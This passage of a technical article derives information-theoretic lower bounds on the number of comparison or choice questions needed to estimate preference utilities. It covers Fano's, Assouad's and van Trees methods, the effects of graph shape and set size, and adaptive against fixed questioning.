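Two candidates lie on one line, and a learner who knows that line has only one number to estimate, so the resulting bound does not depend on the dimension. Moving the candidates to a direction that the questions cover poorly does not strengthen the bound, because the design norm gives less weight to errors in that direction, by the same factor. With 100 features the learner has 100 numbers to estimate, so a proof needs candidates that differ in many directions.

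### Exponentially many candidates: Fano's inequality

Suppose the truth is equally likely to be any of $M$ candidates. Naming it takes $\log M$ nats of information (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, about 1.44 bits). If the answers carry much less than that, most guesses must be wrong. Fano's inequality makes this precise:

$$P(\text{wrong guess}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\frac1M\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,P_0)+\log 2}{\log M}.$$

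Here $P_j$ is the distribution of all $T$ answers under candidate $j$, and $P_0$ can be any reference distribution. The average KL divergence of the $P_j$ from $P_0$ is an upper bound on the information the answers carry about which candidate is true. A convenient reference is $\theta=0$, under which the person chooses at random. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) calls Fano's inequality the oldest tool for such impossibility results and arguably still the most versatile.

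The candidates should be numerous, well separated and close to zero. A set of points with a guaranteed minimum separation is a packing. Assume that the questions cover every direction, so $V$ is invertible, and take the ball of radius $4s$ around zero in the design norm. Keep adding points to it, each at least $2s$ from all earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point of the ball is then within $2s$ of some candidate, so balls of radius $2s$ around the candidates cover the whole ball. Halving the radius of a $d$-dimensional ball divides its volume by $2^d$, so covering it takes at least

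$$M \ge 2^d$$

of them. Ten features allow at least 1,024 candidates, and a hundred allow more than $10^{30}$.

No candidate is further than $4s$ from zero, so each has $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,P_0)\le 16Ts^2$. Fano's inequality becomes

$$P(\text{wrong guess}) \ge 1-\frac{16Ts^2}{d\log2}-\frac1d .$$

It remains to choose the radius. With

$$s^2=\frac{d\log 2}{64\,T},$$

the middle term is one quarter, and the chance of a wrong guess is at least one half whenever $d\ge4$. Multiplying by $s^2$ completes the proof:

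$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\sup_{\theta} E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_V^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\log2}{128}\cdot\frac dT \;\approx\; 0.0054\,\frac dT .$$

For $d=100$, identifying the true candidate takes at least 69 nats of information, but the answers carry at most $(d\log 2)/4$, or about 17 nats. Asking more questions would give more information about these candidates, but the proof then uses candidates that are closer together.

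Shah and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues, build the packing from binary strings that differ in many positions, then rotate and stretch them so that design-norm distance matches the number of differing positions. Both papers print the final inequality with a factor of $\frac12$, where the rounding argument above gives $\frac14$ if the inequality is written in terms of the full separation $2s$. This affects only the constant, which is at most about 1/20,000 in Shah and colleagues' proof (own calculation). Bounds of this kind therefore show how the error scales but are of little use for setting a budget.

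Maximum likelihood achieves this rate for pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that its squared design-norm error is of order $d/T$ for a fixed bound $B$.

The factor $d$ comes from $\log M$, so restricting the parameter can reduce it. Yao and colleagues study the case where only $k$ of the $d$ features matter to the person and the learner does not know which. A packing of such parameters has $\log M$ of order $k\log(1+d/2k)$, which replaces $d$ in the bound. If ten of 1,000 features matter, the factor is about 39 instead of 1,000. As written, their proof covers only designs with diagonal $V$, because otherwise the rotation produces candidates with more than $k$ non-zero entries (own check).

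### One sign per coordinate: Assouad's method

Another way to recover the dimension is to play Le Cam's game once per coordinate. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) describes Assouad's method as turning an estimation problem into many binary tests. Choose $d$ vectors $w_1,\dots,w_d$ that have length one in the design norm and are orthogonal in it ($w_i^\top V w_j=0$ for $i\neq j$). The candidates are the $2^d$ corners of a hypercube,

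$$\theta_v = a\sum_{i=1}^d v_i w_i,\qquad v_i\in\{-1,+1\}.$$

An estimate with the wrong sign in coordinate $i$ is off by at least $a$ in that coordinate, and squared errors add up over coordinates. The learner therefore faces $d$ separate guesses, each with a cost of $a^2$ for a mistake. If every corner is equally likely,

$$\sup_\theta E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_V^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d\,a^2}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{flip}}}{2}}\right),$$

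where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{flip}}$ is the largest divergence between two corners that differ in one sign. Such corners are $2a$ apart, so the divergence is at most $4Ta^2$. With $a^2=1/(8T)$, the bound is

$$\frac{d}{32\,T},$$

exactly $d$ times Le Cam's bound, and about six times as large as the one from Fano's inequality.

Assouad's method needs a loss that splits into coordinates, as squared error does. Fano's inequality needs only separated candidates, so it also works for goals such as recovering a ranking. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) notes that both methods are typically hard to apply when later questions depend on earlier answers.

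### Where K went

The number of options $K$ affects the final bound only through $V$, because each choice probability is at most $2/K$, which cancels the number of terms in the sum. In the earlier example with five features, $V$ is the same whether every question shows all ten options $\pm e_1,\dots,\pm e_5$ or the questions rotate through the five opposite pairs, so the lower bound is also the same.

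This is easy to miss because papers scale the design norm differently. Zhu and colleagues average over the pairs in each question, which makes their squared norm $2K/(K-1)$ times the one here. The factor is 4 for pairs and approaches 2 for large sets. Shah and colleagues sum over the pairs, which makes their squared norm $K^2$ times the one here. With their scaling, the lower bound proved above would be $K^2d/T$, even though the learning problem is the same. Their own theorem for winner-only answers covers a broader class of choice models and has further factors that depend on $K$. They treat $K$ as a constant, citing advice to show people no more than seven options.

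### From d/T to d²/T

The design norm gives little weight to errors in directions that the questions barely cover, while ordinary squared error, $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2$, weights all directions equally. The total information in a winner-only answer is at most 1, so the trace of $V$ is at most 1, spread over $d$ directions.

If the questions cover all directions equally, each direction has information of at most $1/d$. Ordinary squared error is then at least $d$ times the squared design-norm error, so the bound rises from order $d/T$ to order $d^2/T$. This is because there are $d$ numbers to estimate, and each effectively gets only $T/d$ of the answers.

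Even when the design is uneven, the weakest direction has information of at most $1/d$. That direction alone gives a lower bound of only order $d/T$, because it supports only the two candidates in Le Cam's method. The proof needs many weak directions. These exist because the trace of $V$, the sum of its eigenvalues, is at most 1, so fewer than half of the eigenvalues can exceed $2/d$. The candidates come from the space spanned by the other eigenvectors, which has dimension at least $d/2$.

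The rest of the proof runs as before. An ordinary ball of radius $4s$ in this space has room for at least $2^{d/2}$ candidates separated by $2s$. Each has KL divergence from zero of at most

$$T\cdot\frac2d\cdot(4s)^2=\frac{32\,Ts^2}{d}.$$

Setting $s^2=d^2\log2/(256T)$ makes this a quarter of $\frac d2\log2$, so Fano's inequality gives a wrong guess at least half the time for $d\ge8$. The result is

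$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\sup_\theta E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{\log2}{512}\cdot\frac{d^2}{T}\;\approx\;0.00135\,\frac{d^2}{T}$$

for every fixed list of questions, whatever the size of the sets. Shah and colleagues obtain the same order, $N^2/T$, for pairwise comparisons of $N$ separate items. They also use the trace, but reorder the coordinates of their binary strings so that the candidates differ mostly in weakly covered directions.

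For pairs the proof can be slightly sharper. The factor $p(1-p)$ never exceeds one quarter, so the information never exceeds its value at equal utilities and the KL bound halves. This doubles the final constants:

| Lower bound from Fano's inequality | $d=10$ | $d=100$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared design-norm error, any $K$ | $0.054/T$ | $0.54/T$ |
| Squared design-norm error, $K=2$ | $0.11/T$ | $1.1/T$ |
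| Ordinary squared error, any $K$ | $0.135/T$ | $13.5/T$ |
| Ordinary squared error, $K=2$ | $0.27/T$ | $27/T$ |
| Questions for ordinary squared error of 0.001, any $K$ | 135 | 13,500 |
| Questions for ordinary squared error of 0.001, $K=2$ | 271 | 27,100 |

Increasing the number of features tenfold multiplies the design-norm bound by 10 and the ordinary bound by 100, both for pairs and for larger sets. The figures for $K=2$ are higher because they use the tighter KL bound, and do not mean that pairs are harder to learn from.

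### Why the theorems assume a minimum number of questions

A lower bound of order $d^2/T$ cannot hold for very small $T$. If $\theta$ has length at most $B$, a learner who ignores the answers and always reports zero has squared error at most $B^2$, so no valid lower bound can exceed $B^2$. The bound therefore requires $T$ to be at least of order $d^2/B^2$.

In the proof, this condition ensures that the candidates are allowed parameters. They must have length at most $B$, and the KL bound also needs them to have length at most $\frac13$. Write $b$ for the smaller of the two. For ordinary squared error the ball has radius $4s$, and requiring $4s\le b$ gives

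$$T\;\ge\;\frac{\log2}{16}\cdot\frac{d^2}{b^2}.$$

With $b=\frac13$, the threshold is 39 questions for $d=10$ and 3,900 for $d=100$. The worst-case squared error is at least $b^2/32$ at the threshold, and also below it, because a learner with fewer questions can do no better.

The condition for the design-norm bound depends on the questions. A ball in the design norm stretches furthest in the direction they cover worst, where $V$ has its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$. It fits inside the allowed set if

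$$T\;\ge\;\frac{\log2}{4}\cdot\frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}b^2}.$$

Even with perfectly balanced questions, for which $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most $1/d$, this requires 156 questions for $d=10$ and 15,600 for $d=100$. If the worst-covered direction gets a tenth of that coverage, ten times as many questions are needed. The result from Yao and colleagues depends on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue in the same way, while the one from Shah and colleagues uses the sum of the reciprocals of all the non-zero eigenvalues. If the questions miss some directions entirely, the rank of $V$ replaces $d$ in the design-norm bound, as Yao and colleagues point out.

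Zhu and colleagues use a similar condition to prove a lower bound of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/T}$ on the suboptimality gap for pairwise questions, where $\Lambda$ measures how poorly the questions cover the features of the best options. Their theorem assumes that $T$ is at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$. At that threshold the bound is a constant, and it shrinks as $T$ grows.

### A shorter route: Cramér-Rao and van Trees

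The Cramér-Rao inequality gives the same rates almost at once. At equal utilities, $T$ answers have total information $TV$, so the covariance matrix of an unbiased estimator is at least $(TV)^{-1}$. Its squared design-norm error is at least the trace of $V(TV)^{-1}$, which is exactly $d/T$. Its ordinary squared error is at least

$$\frac1T\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1})\;\ge\;\frac{d^2}{T\operatorname{tr}V}\;\ge\;\frac{d^2}{T},$$

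because the reciprocals of $d$ positive numbers that add up to at most 1 must add up to at least $d^2$.

This inequality covers only unbiased estimators, and sensible methods are often biased, including maximum likelihood restricted to parameters of length at most $B$ and any method that shrinks its estimates towards zero. With ten features and ten questions, the inequality gives a squared error of at least 10, but an estimator that always reports zero has a squared error of at most 1 if $B=1$. Hajek and colleagues prove a Cramér-Rao bound for rankings with the same limitation. They suspect that the same scaling holds for all estimators, but do not have a proof.

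The van Trees inequality removes the restriction by averaging over possible truths. According to *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hajek and Le Cam* (2024), few statisticians knew this 1968 result before Gill and Levit drew attention to it in 1995 as a Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound. Suppose nature draws a coordinate $\theta_i$ from a probability density $\pi$ on an interval. For every estimator, biased or not,

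$$E(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{E[I_{ii}]+J},\qquad J=\int\frac{\pi'(x)^2}{\pi(x)}\,dx .$$

$I_{ii}$ is the total information that the answers give about $\theta_i$, and $J$ measures how much the learner already knows from the density. The worst-case risk is at least as large as this average, so the inequality also bounds the minimax risk. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) sets out the usual conditions: the density must fall to zero at both ends of the interval, $J$ must be finite, and the answer probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameter, as the MNL probabilities do.

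Hajek and colleagues use a density proportional to $\cos^2$, for which $J=\pi^2/a^2$ on the interval from $-a$ to $a$ (here $\pi$ is the number). The same choice works for shared features. Draw each coordinate independently with $a=B/\sqrt d$, so that $\theta$ never has length above $B$. Then add up the $d$ inequalities. One winner-only answer has total information of at most 1 at every $\theta$, so the $E[I_{ii}]$ add up to at most $T$, and

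$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\sup_\theta E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{d^2}{T+\pi^2d^2/B^2}$$

for any $K$ (own calculation). No packing is necessary, and there is no separate minimum sample size. The second term in the denominator takes over when $T$ is small and keeps the bound below $B^2/\pi^2$.

The constant is also far better. With $B=1$, a squared error of 0.001 requires at least 99,000 questions for $d=10$ and 9.9 million for $d=100$, over 700 times the figures from Fano's inequality for general $K$. These bounds are close to the number of questions actually needed when opposite feature vectors are available. If the learner asks equally often about each of the $d$ pairs $\pm e_i$, maximum likelihood has a large-sample squared error of at most $d(d+1.4)/T$. It therefore reaches 0.001 with about 114,000 pairwise questions for $d=10$ and 10.1 million for $d=100$ (own calculations). Larger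 sets with winner-only answers could reduce these counts by at most about 13% for $d=10$ and 2% for $d=100$.

The van Trees argument applies only to squared error and smooth models. It does not directly cover a learner who wants only the best option or the correct order, so proofs for those goals again use tests between candidates. When the learner also decides when to stop, the proofs use a change-of-measure lemma that allows for a random number of questions.

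## One utility per item: which sets are compared, and how large they are

A list of pairwise questions forms a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins two items if the learner asks anyone to compare them. With one utility per item, if the graph has two separate parts, the answers contain no information about how the items in one part compare with those in the other. If the graph is connected, the learner can recover all the utilities with enough answers, but some connected graphs need over thirty times as many answers as others.

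### What the shape of the graph costs

Shah and colleagues describe the graph by its Laplacian matrix,

$$L = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_{i_t}-e_{j_t})(e_{i_t}-e_{j_t})^\top,$$

where question $t$ compares items $i_t$ and $j_t$, and $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For pairs, $L$ is four times the design matrix $V$, so $\|\hat u-u\|_L^2$ is the squared design-norm error on a different scale.

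Under this measure, the minimax squared error is of order $N/T$ for every connected graph, whatever its shape, when $B$ is fixed and $T$ is large enough. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate. When the utilities are nearly equal, its large-sample squared error is $4(N-1)/T$ (own calculation).

For ordinary squared error the shape does matter. Besides the lower bound of order $N^2/T$, which holds for every graph, Shah and colleagues prove an upper bound of order

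$$\frac{N}{\lambda_2(L)\,T},$$

where $\lambda_2(L)$, the spectral gap, is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $L$. The trace of $L$ is always 2, so its $N-1$ non-zero eigenvalues average $2/(N-1)$ and the gap cannot exceed that. A graph whose gap is of order $1/N$ achieves the best possible rate, $N^2/T$.

The non-zero eigenvalues of the complete graph, in which people compare every pair equally often, all equal $2/(N-1)$. A star, in which every question compares a central item with one of the others, has a gap of $1/(N-1)$ and also achieves the best rate. A path, in which people compare only neighbours in a row of items, has a gap of about $\pi^2/N^3$. The theorem then places the error between orders $N^3/T$ and $N^4/T$, which is worse than the star, but the two bounds differ by a factor of $N$.

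Shah and colleagues conjecture that the true rate is $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)/T$, where $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)$ is the sum of the reciprocals of the non-zero eigenvalues of $L$. They prove this for a model in which people give noisy numerical scores for the difference between two items, but not for models in which people make choices.

For the Bradley-Terry model, the van Trees inequality proves the lower half of the conjecture. Describe the utilities by their coordinates along the eigenvectors of $L$. Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds one quarter, $T$ comparisons have information of at most $T\lambda_i/4$ about the $i$-th coordinate. Draw each coordinate independently from the $\cos^2$ density used earlier, on an interval from $-a_i$ to $a_i$ with $a_i = 2\pi/\sqrt{T\lambda_i}$. The prior then contributes $J = T\lambda_i/4$, and adding up the coordinates gives

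$$\inf_{\hat u}\sup_u E\|\hat u-u\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i\ge2}\frac{2}{T\lambda_i} \;=\; \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)}{T}.$$

The utilities stay within $B$ if $T \ge 4\pi^2\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)/B^2$, which is the condition in Shah and colleagues' theorems with a different constant (own calculation).

The upper half holds in large samples. If $B=1$, two utilities differ by at most 2, so $p(1-p)$ is at least 0.105 and the squared error of maximum likelihood is asymptotically at most $9.5\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)/T$. This argument does not show how many answers are needed to get near that limit. For the path, $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)$ is about $N^3/6$, so the large-sample rate is $N^3/T$ and the upper bound of order $N^4/T$ is too high.

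When the utilities are nearly equal, the large-sample error is $4\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)/T$. The table uses this formula for 100 items and a total squared error of 1, or a typical error of 0.1 per item (own calculations).

| Graph on 100 items | Pairwise questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| Complete: every pair | 19,600 |
| Star: one item against each of the others | 38,800 |
| Barbell: all pairs within two groups of 50, and one pair linking the groups | 274,000 |
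| Cycle: neighbours in a ring | 333,000 |
| Path: neighbours in a row | 660,000 |

Errors accumulate along the path. With 19,600 questions, each of its 99 neighbouring pairs gets 198 comparisons, so the estimated difference between two neighbours has a standard error of 0.14. The learner must add up 99 of these differences to compare the first item with the last, which raises the standard error to 1.4. In a star with the same number of questions, any two items are at most two steps apart, so the standard error never exceeds 0.20. The barbell also has short routes, but every comparison between its two groups depends on a single pair that gets only one question in 2,451.

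The complete graph does best even though each pair is compared only about four times, because most of the information about any two items comes indirectly, from comparisons with the other 98. But a learner need not ask about every pair. When the number of questions is small, Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander, a graph with few lines per item but no bottleneck. It has the same rate as the complete graph, which needs 4,950 questions to include each pair once.

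They also tested graph shapes with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. In each of the three experiments, each of 140 workers was randomly assigned to one of five graphs. The complete graph generally gave the smallest errors and the path the largest, although real workers may not follow the model.

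### Naming the best of K

For larger sets, Shah and colleagues' Laplacian is $K^2$ times $V$. Their theorem covers any choice model that depends only on utility differences and meets a curvature condition. Let $F$ be the probability that the person picks the first of the $K$ options, and let $H$ be a matrix that the Hessian of $-\log F$ always equals or exceeds. Then the minimax squared error $R_T$ satisfies

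$$c_1\,\frac{\inf F}{K^2\lambda_{\max}(H)\,\sup\|\nabla F\|^2_{H^\dagger}}\cdot\frac{N^2}{T}\;\le\;R_T\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{K^2\sup\|\nabla\log F\|^2}{\lambda_2(H)^2}\cdot\frac{N}{\lambda_2(L)\,T},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are universal constants, and the infimum and suprema run over all utilities between $-B$ and $B$. (The theorem as printed has $N^2$ in the upper bound, but its proof gives $N$.) Shah and colleagues conclude that the best rate remains $N^2/T$ for any fixed $K$, with $K$ affecting only the factors in front. They leave the best choice of $K$ to a more refined analysis.

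Under the MNL model with nearly equal utilities, one can work out those factors exactly. Every choice probability is $1/K$, so

$$H=\frac1K\Big(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{K}\Big),\qquad \|\nabla F\|^2_{H^\dagger}=\frac{K-1}{K^2},\qquad \|\nabla\log F\|^2=1-\frac1K .$$

If the learner spreads the sets evenly over the items, then $\lambda_2(L)=K(K-1)/(N-1)$. For large $N$, the factor multiplying $N^2/T$ becomes $1/(K-1)$ in the lower bound and $K^2$ in the upper bound. Using the exact information gives a factor of $K/(K-1)$, because the total information in a winner-only answer is $1-1/K$, divided among $N-1$ directions.

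| $K$ | Lower bound, $1/(K-1)$ | Exact, $K/(K-1)$ | Upper bound, $K^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 100 |

The bounds omit $c_1$ and $c_2$, so only the change from row to row is meaningful (own calculations). Going from pairs to sets of ten divides the lower bound by 9 but multiplies the upper bound by 25, so the theorem alone doesn't show whether a larger $K$ reduces or increases the error. The exact error falls by a factor of 1.8.

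Both bounds are loose for similar reasons. The lower-bound proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separately to each of the $K$ answers, as if one change in utilities could have the largest possible effect on all $K$ probabilities at once. This overstates the KL divergence by a factor of $K-1$. The upper-bound proof treats the whole squared length of the score as if it could lie in any single direction, which loosens the bound by another factor of $K-1$. It also drops a factor of $1/K$ that appears in the proof's trace calculation. Without these two losses in the upper-bound proof, the upper bound's factor would be exactly $K/(K-1)$.

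There is also an error in the example that Shah and colleagues use to show that the MNL model meets the curvature condition. With $S=\sum_j e^{u_j}$, they print the Hessian of $-\log F$ as

$$\frac{e^{u_1}}{S^4}\Big(S\operatorname{diag}(e^u)-e^u(e^u)^\top\Big),\qquad\text{but it should be}\qquad \frac{1}{S^2}\Big(S\operatorname{diag}(e^u)-e^u(e^u)^\top\Big)=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

The printed formula has an extra factor of $e^{u_1}/S^2$, so it changes when every utility rises by the same amount, which is impossible in a model that depends only on differences between utilities. When all utilities are zero, the formula's value is too small by a factor of $K^2$. MNL still meets the condition, and the theorem still holds, since it applies to any valid $H$. But a reader who took $H$ from the printed formula would get an upper bound that grows like $K^6$ instead of $K^2$. The lower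 bound would not change, because the error cancels (own check).

### Ranking the whole set

Hajek and colleagues prove two lower bounds for rankings. In the first, an oracle shows the learner the noisy utilities. Let $n_i$ be the number of questions that include item $i$, with the items numbered from the least to the most frequent. For the Plackett-Luce model,

$$\inf_{\hat u}\sup_u E\|\hat u-u\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2+\dfrac{2\pi^2}{B^2(n_1+n_2)}}\;\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac1{n_i}.$$

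This bound applies to every estimator, biased or not. It depends on how often each item appears but not on which items appear together, because a learner who sees the noisy utilities does not need comparisons. A good comparison graph and a bad one therefore give the same bound if their item counts are the same. The bound mainly implies that the total number of item appearances, $TK$, must be at least of order $N$ before the average error per item can become small.

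Their second bound, of the Cramér-Rao type, covers only unbiased estimators but does take the graph into account. Hajek and colleagues give each pair in a question a weight of $1/(K-1)$, so that the weights around an item add up to its number of appearances. If $\lambda_2,\dots,\lambda_N$ are the non-zero eigenvalues of the resulting Laplacian, then for sets of equal size

$$\sup_u E\|\hat u-u\|^2\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac{H_K}{K}\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\;\ge\;\frac{(N-1)^2}{T\,(K-H_K)} .$$

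The sum plays the same role as $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)$ does for pairs, and becomes infinite when the graph is disconnected. The factor in front of it is 4 for pairs and 1.41 for rankings of ten, and approaches 1 for very long rankings. Longer rankings therefore reduce this bound by at most a factor of four if the number of item appearances is fixed, but by a factor that grows almost in proportion to $K$ if the number of questions is fixed.

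Maximum likelihood comes close to these bounds. If the learner draws the sets at random, its squared error is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac{N^2\log N}{TK}$$

for fixed $B$, which exceeds the oracle bound by a factor of $\log N$. Hajek and colleagues prove the same order for rank breaking, with all the pairs or only those with no item in common. For a general graph their upper bounds depend on the spectral gap, because a large gap guarantees many comparisons across every possible division of the items into two groups.

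The constants in these guarantees are far too large for planning a survey. For 100 items, pairwise questions and a squared error of 1, the guarantee requires about 12 million questions even with $B$ close to zero (own calculation), while the Cramér-Rao formula gives 19,600.

### A budget for 100 items

The three answer types can be compared on the same target. All figures are for nearly equal utilities and use the exact information (own calculations). In the even designs, every pair of items appears together about equally often. The chains of ten-item sets use only 11 different sets, each sharing one item with the next. For pairs, the chain is the path from the earlier table.

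| Answer | Questions, even design | Item appearances, even design | Questions, chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better of 2 | 19,600 | 39,200 | 660,000 |
| Best of 10 | 10,900 | 109,000 | 50,100 |
| Full ranking of 10 | 1,390 | 13,900 | 6,380 |

Asking people for the best of ten items instead of the better of two nearly halves the number of questions, but they look at 2.8 times as many items in total. If the time per question grows in proportion to the number of items, pairs take less time overall. Full rankings need far fewer questions and show people fewer items in total, but ranking ten items takes more effort than picking one.

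A bad design also matters less when sets are larger. A chain of pairs needs 34 times as many questions as an even design, while a chain of ten-item sets needs 4.6 times as many, for both winners and rankings. The ratio is smaller because the ten-item chain has 11 links instead of 99, so fewer errors add up.

These figures apply to unbiased estimators and to maximum likelihood in large samples. A biased method might need fewer answers, but not many fewer. With $B=1$, no method can reach a squared error of 1 with fewer than about 4,500 winner-only questions, for any $K$ and any fixed design (own calculation, applying the van Trees inequality to items paired so that their utilities are opposite). For rankings of ten in an even design, the oracle bound gives a minimum of about 450.

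### Many people with related tastes

So far everyone has had the same utilities. If $M$ people each have their own, unrelated utilities, the learner must solve $M$ separate problems. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, assume that everyone's utilities depend on the same few hidden features. Person $i$ has a vector of $r$ weights, item $j$ has a vector of $r$ features, and the person's utility for the item is the inner product of the two vectors. The $M\times N$ table of utilities then has rank $r$, and about $r(M+N)$ numbers describe it. For 1,000 people, 100 items and $r=5$, that is about 5,500 numbers instead of 99,000.

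In their pairwise model, each question goes to a random person and asks about a random pair. When all pairs are equally likely and $T$ is large, they prove that the root-mean-square error over the whole table is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{rM}{T}}$$

for fixed $B$. They also give an estimator that maximises the likelihood with a penalty on the sum of the table's singular values, which favours low rank. Its error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor when there are at least as many people as items. For a given average error, the number of questions per person is then of order $r$, apart from the logarithm, whereas learning each person's utilities separately takes order $N$.

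A disconnected graph is less of a problem here. A shop might ask people to compare cars with cars and phones with phones, but never a car with a phone. The answers still cannot show whether someone values a particular car more than a particular phone. But because the same hidden weights affect both categories, a person's choices among cars can improve the estimates of their preferences among phones.

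Negahban and colleagues find that the required number of questions falls by a factor of about $K$ when each person ranks $K$ items. They also extend their method to purchases, where a customer picks one item from a set, but the limit on total information rules out a similar gain for these winner-only answers. Suppose the learner already knew all the item features and only had to learn $r$ weights per person. One answer would have total information of at most the squared length of the longest feature vector, for any $K$. If all items have feature vectors of similar length, the van Trees inequality then gives a root-mean-square error of order $\sqrt{rM/T}$ for every $K$, the same as for pairs (own calculation). The error cannot be smaller if the learner must also learn the item features.

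### Fixed lists against adaptive questions

All these results assume a bound $B$. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) drops the bound and changes the goal. The learner must predict the choice probabilities for every subset of the items, with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each. Confusing a utility difference of 10 with one of 12 then hardly matters, because the two give nearly identical predictions.

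Predicting choices from the full set is not enough for this goal. Suppose three items have choice probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the learner estimates 0.9, 0.075 and 0.025. Each estimate is within 0.025 of the true probability. But when a person chooses between only the last two items, the true probabilities are 0.5 each, while the estimates imply 0.75 and 0.25.

Chierichetti and colleagues prove that a learner who fixes all questions in advance needs at least order

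$$\frac{N^2\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

of them, while an adaptive learner can succeed with order

$$\frac{N\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

questions, all of them pairwise. They also prove a lower bound of this second order for all adaptive learners, even with sets of any size. Larger sets with winner-only answers therefore cannot improve on pairs by more than a constant factor in this problem.

The hard case in their proof consists of $N/2$ pairs of items. The two items in a pair have nearly equal utilities, but each pair is so far above the previous one that its items almost always beat everything below them. When a person chooses from a large set, the winner comes from the highest pair with an item in the set. If both items of that pair are present, the choice is like one toss of a slightly biased coin. If only one is present, the learner can predict the choice and gains nothing from it. Learning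 all the choice probabilities would reveal which half of the $N/2$ coins have the highest chance of heads, and earlier work shows that this requires on the order of $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ tosses or more.

A learner with a fixed list also does not know which items form couples. It learns about a couple only from a question that contains both members and nothing above them. Suppose 100 items are in a random order and a couple has 50 items above it. A pairwise question chosen in advance is useful for that couple with probability 1 in 4,950. With three items the probability rises to about 1 in 3,400, but with ten it falls to about 1 in 46,000, because the set almost always includes an item above the couple (own calculations). This is why the number of questions grows with $N^2$ and large sets do not help.

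The adaptive method of Chierichetti and colleagues first sorts the items approximately, using noisy pairwise comparisons, and groups those of similar utility. It then picks a central item for each group, estimates how each member compares with it, and links the central items in a branching structure. Two items whose relative utility matters are always a few links apart, so errors don't accumulate as they do in the path. If one item is so far ahead that the other would almost never win, the method treats the gap as infinite and stops comparing the two.

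The conference version of *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) Time*, by Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, has a weaker guarantee for the adaptive method, of order $N\log N/\varepsilon^3$. The full version removes the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$. It also shows that $N\log N/\varepsilon^3$ is the right order for a stricter goal, in which the relative error of each choice probability must be small, except for options that people rarely choose.

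The $N^2$ in the lower bound for fixed lists arises for a different reason than the $N^2/T$ of Shah and colleagues. Their rate is for the total squared error over all items, so keeping the average error per item constant takes only order $N$ questions. With a fixed bound $B$, the learner can also reach the goal of Chierichetti and colleagues without adaptation by using a star, in which every other item is compared with the same central one about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ times, for a total of order $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ (own calculation). The extra factor of $N$ arises only when the utilities can be arbitrarily far apart and the learner cannot use earlier answers to find out which items are close.

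## Shared features: how d and K enter when the learner chooses the questions

When options share features, a learner can usually choose among far more questions than it could ever ask. For example, a hundred chatbot responses to one prompt can form 17 trillion sets of ten. But the learner only has to estimate $d$ unknown weights, so the number of answers it needs depends on $d$, on $K$ and on whether people rank the options or only name the best.

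Lee and colleagues study a learner who picks up to $K$ responses for each prompt, sees a person's full ranking of them, and finally chooses one response per prompt. They prove that the suboptimality gap is at least of order $d/(K\sqrt T)$, while their algorithm achieves $d/\sqrt{KT}$ when every set has $K$ options. These rates differ by a factor of $\sqrt K$, which is only a constant for pairs but grows with $K$. A closer look at the proof shows that the lower bound can be raised to match the algorithm's rate.

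### A lower bound for adaptive questions

The hard case in the proof has a single prompt, and every unit vector in $d$ dimensions is the feature vector of some option. Each of the $d$ weights in $\theta$ is either $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, so there are $2^d$ candidates and the learner has to guess $d$ signs. The earlier proof by Assouad's method used the same hypercube of candidates, but it assumed that the questions, and so the design matrix $V$, were fixed in advance.

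To handle questions that depend on earlier answers, Lee and colleagues use a lemma from another field. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied how many noisy function values one needs to find the minimum of an unknown convex function, when each value can guide the choice of the next point. For a random corner of the hypercube, the lemma gives

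$$E[\text{number of wrong signs}] \;\ge\; \frac d2\left(1-\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{d}U_{t,i}}\right).$$

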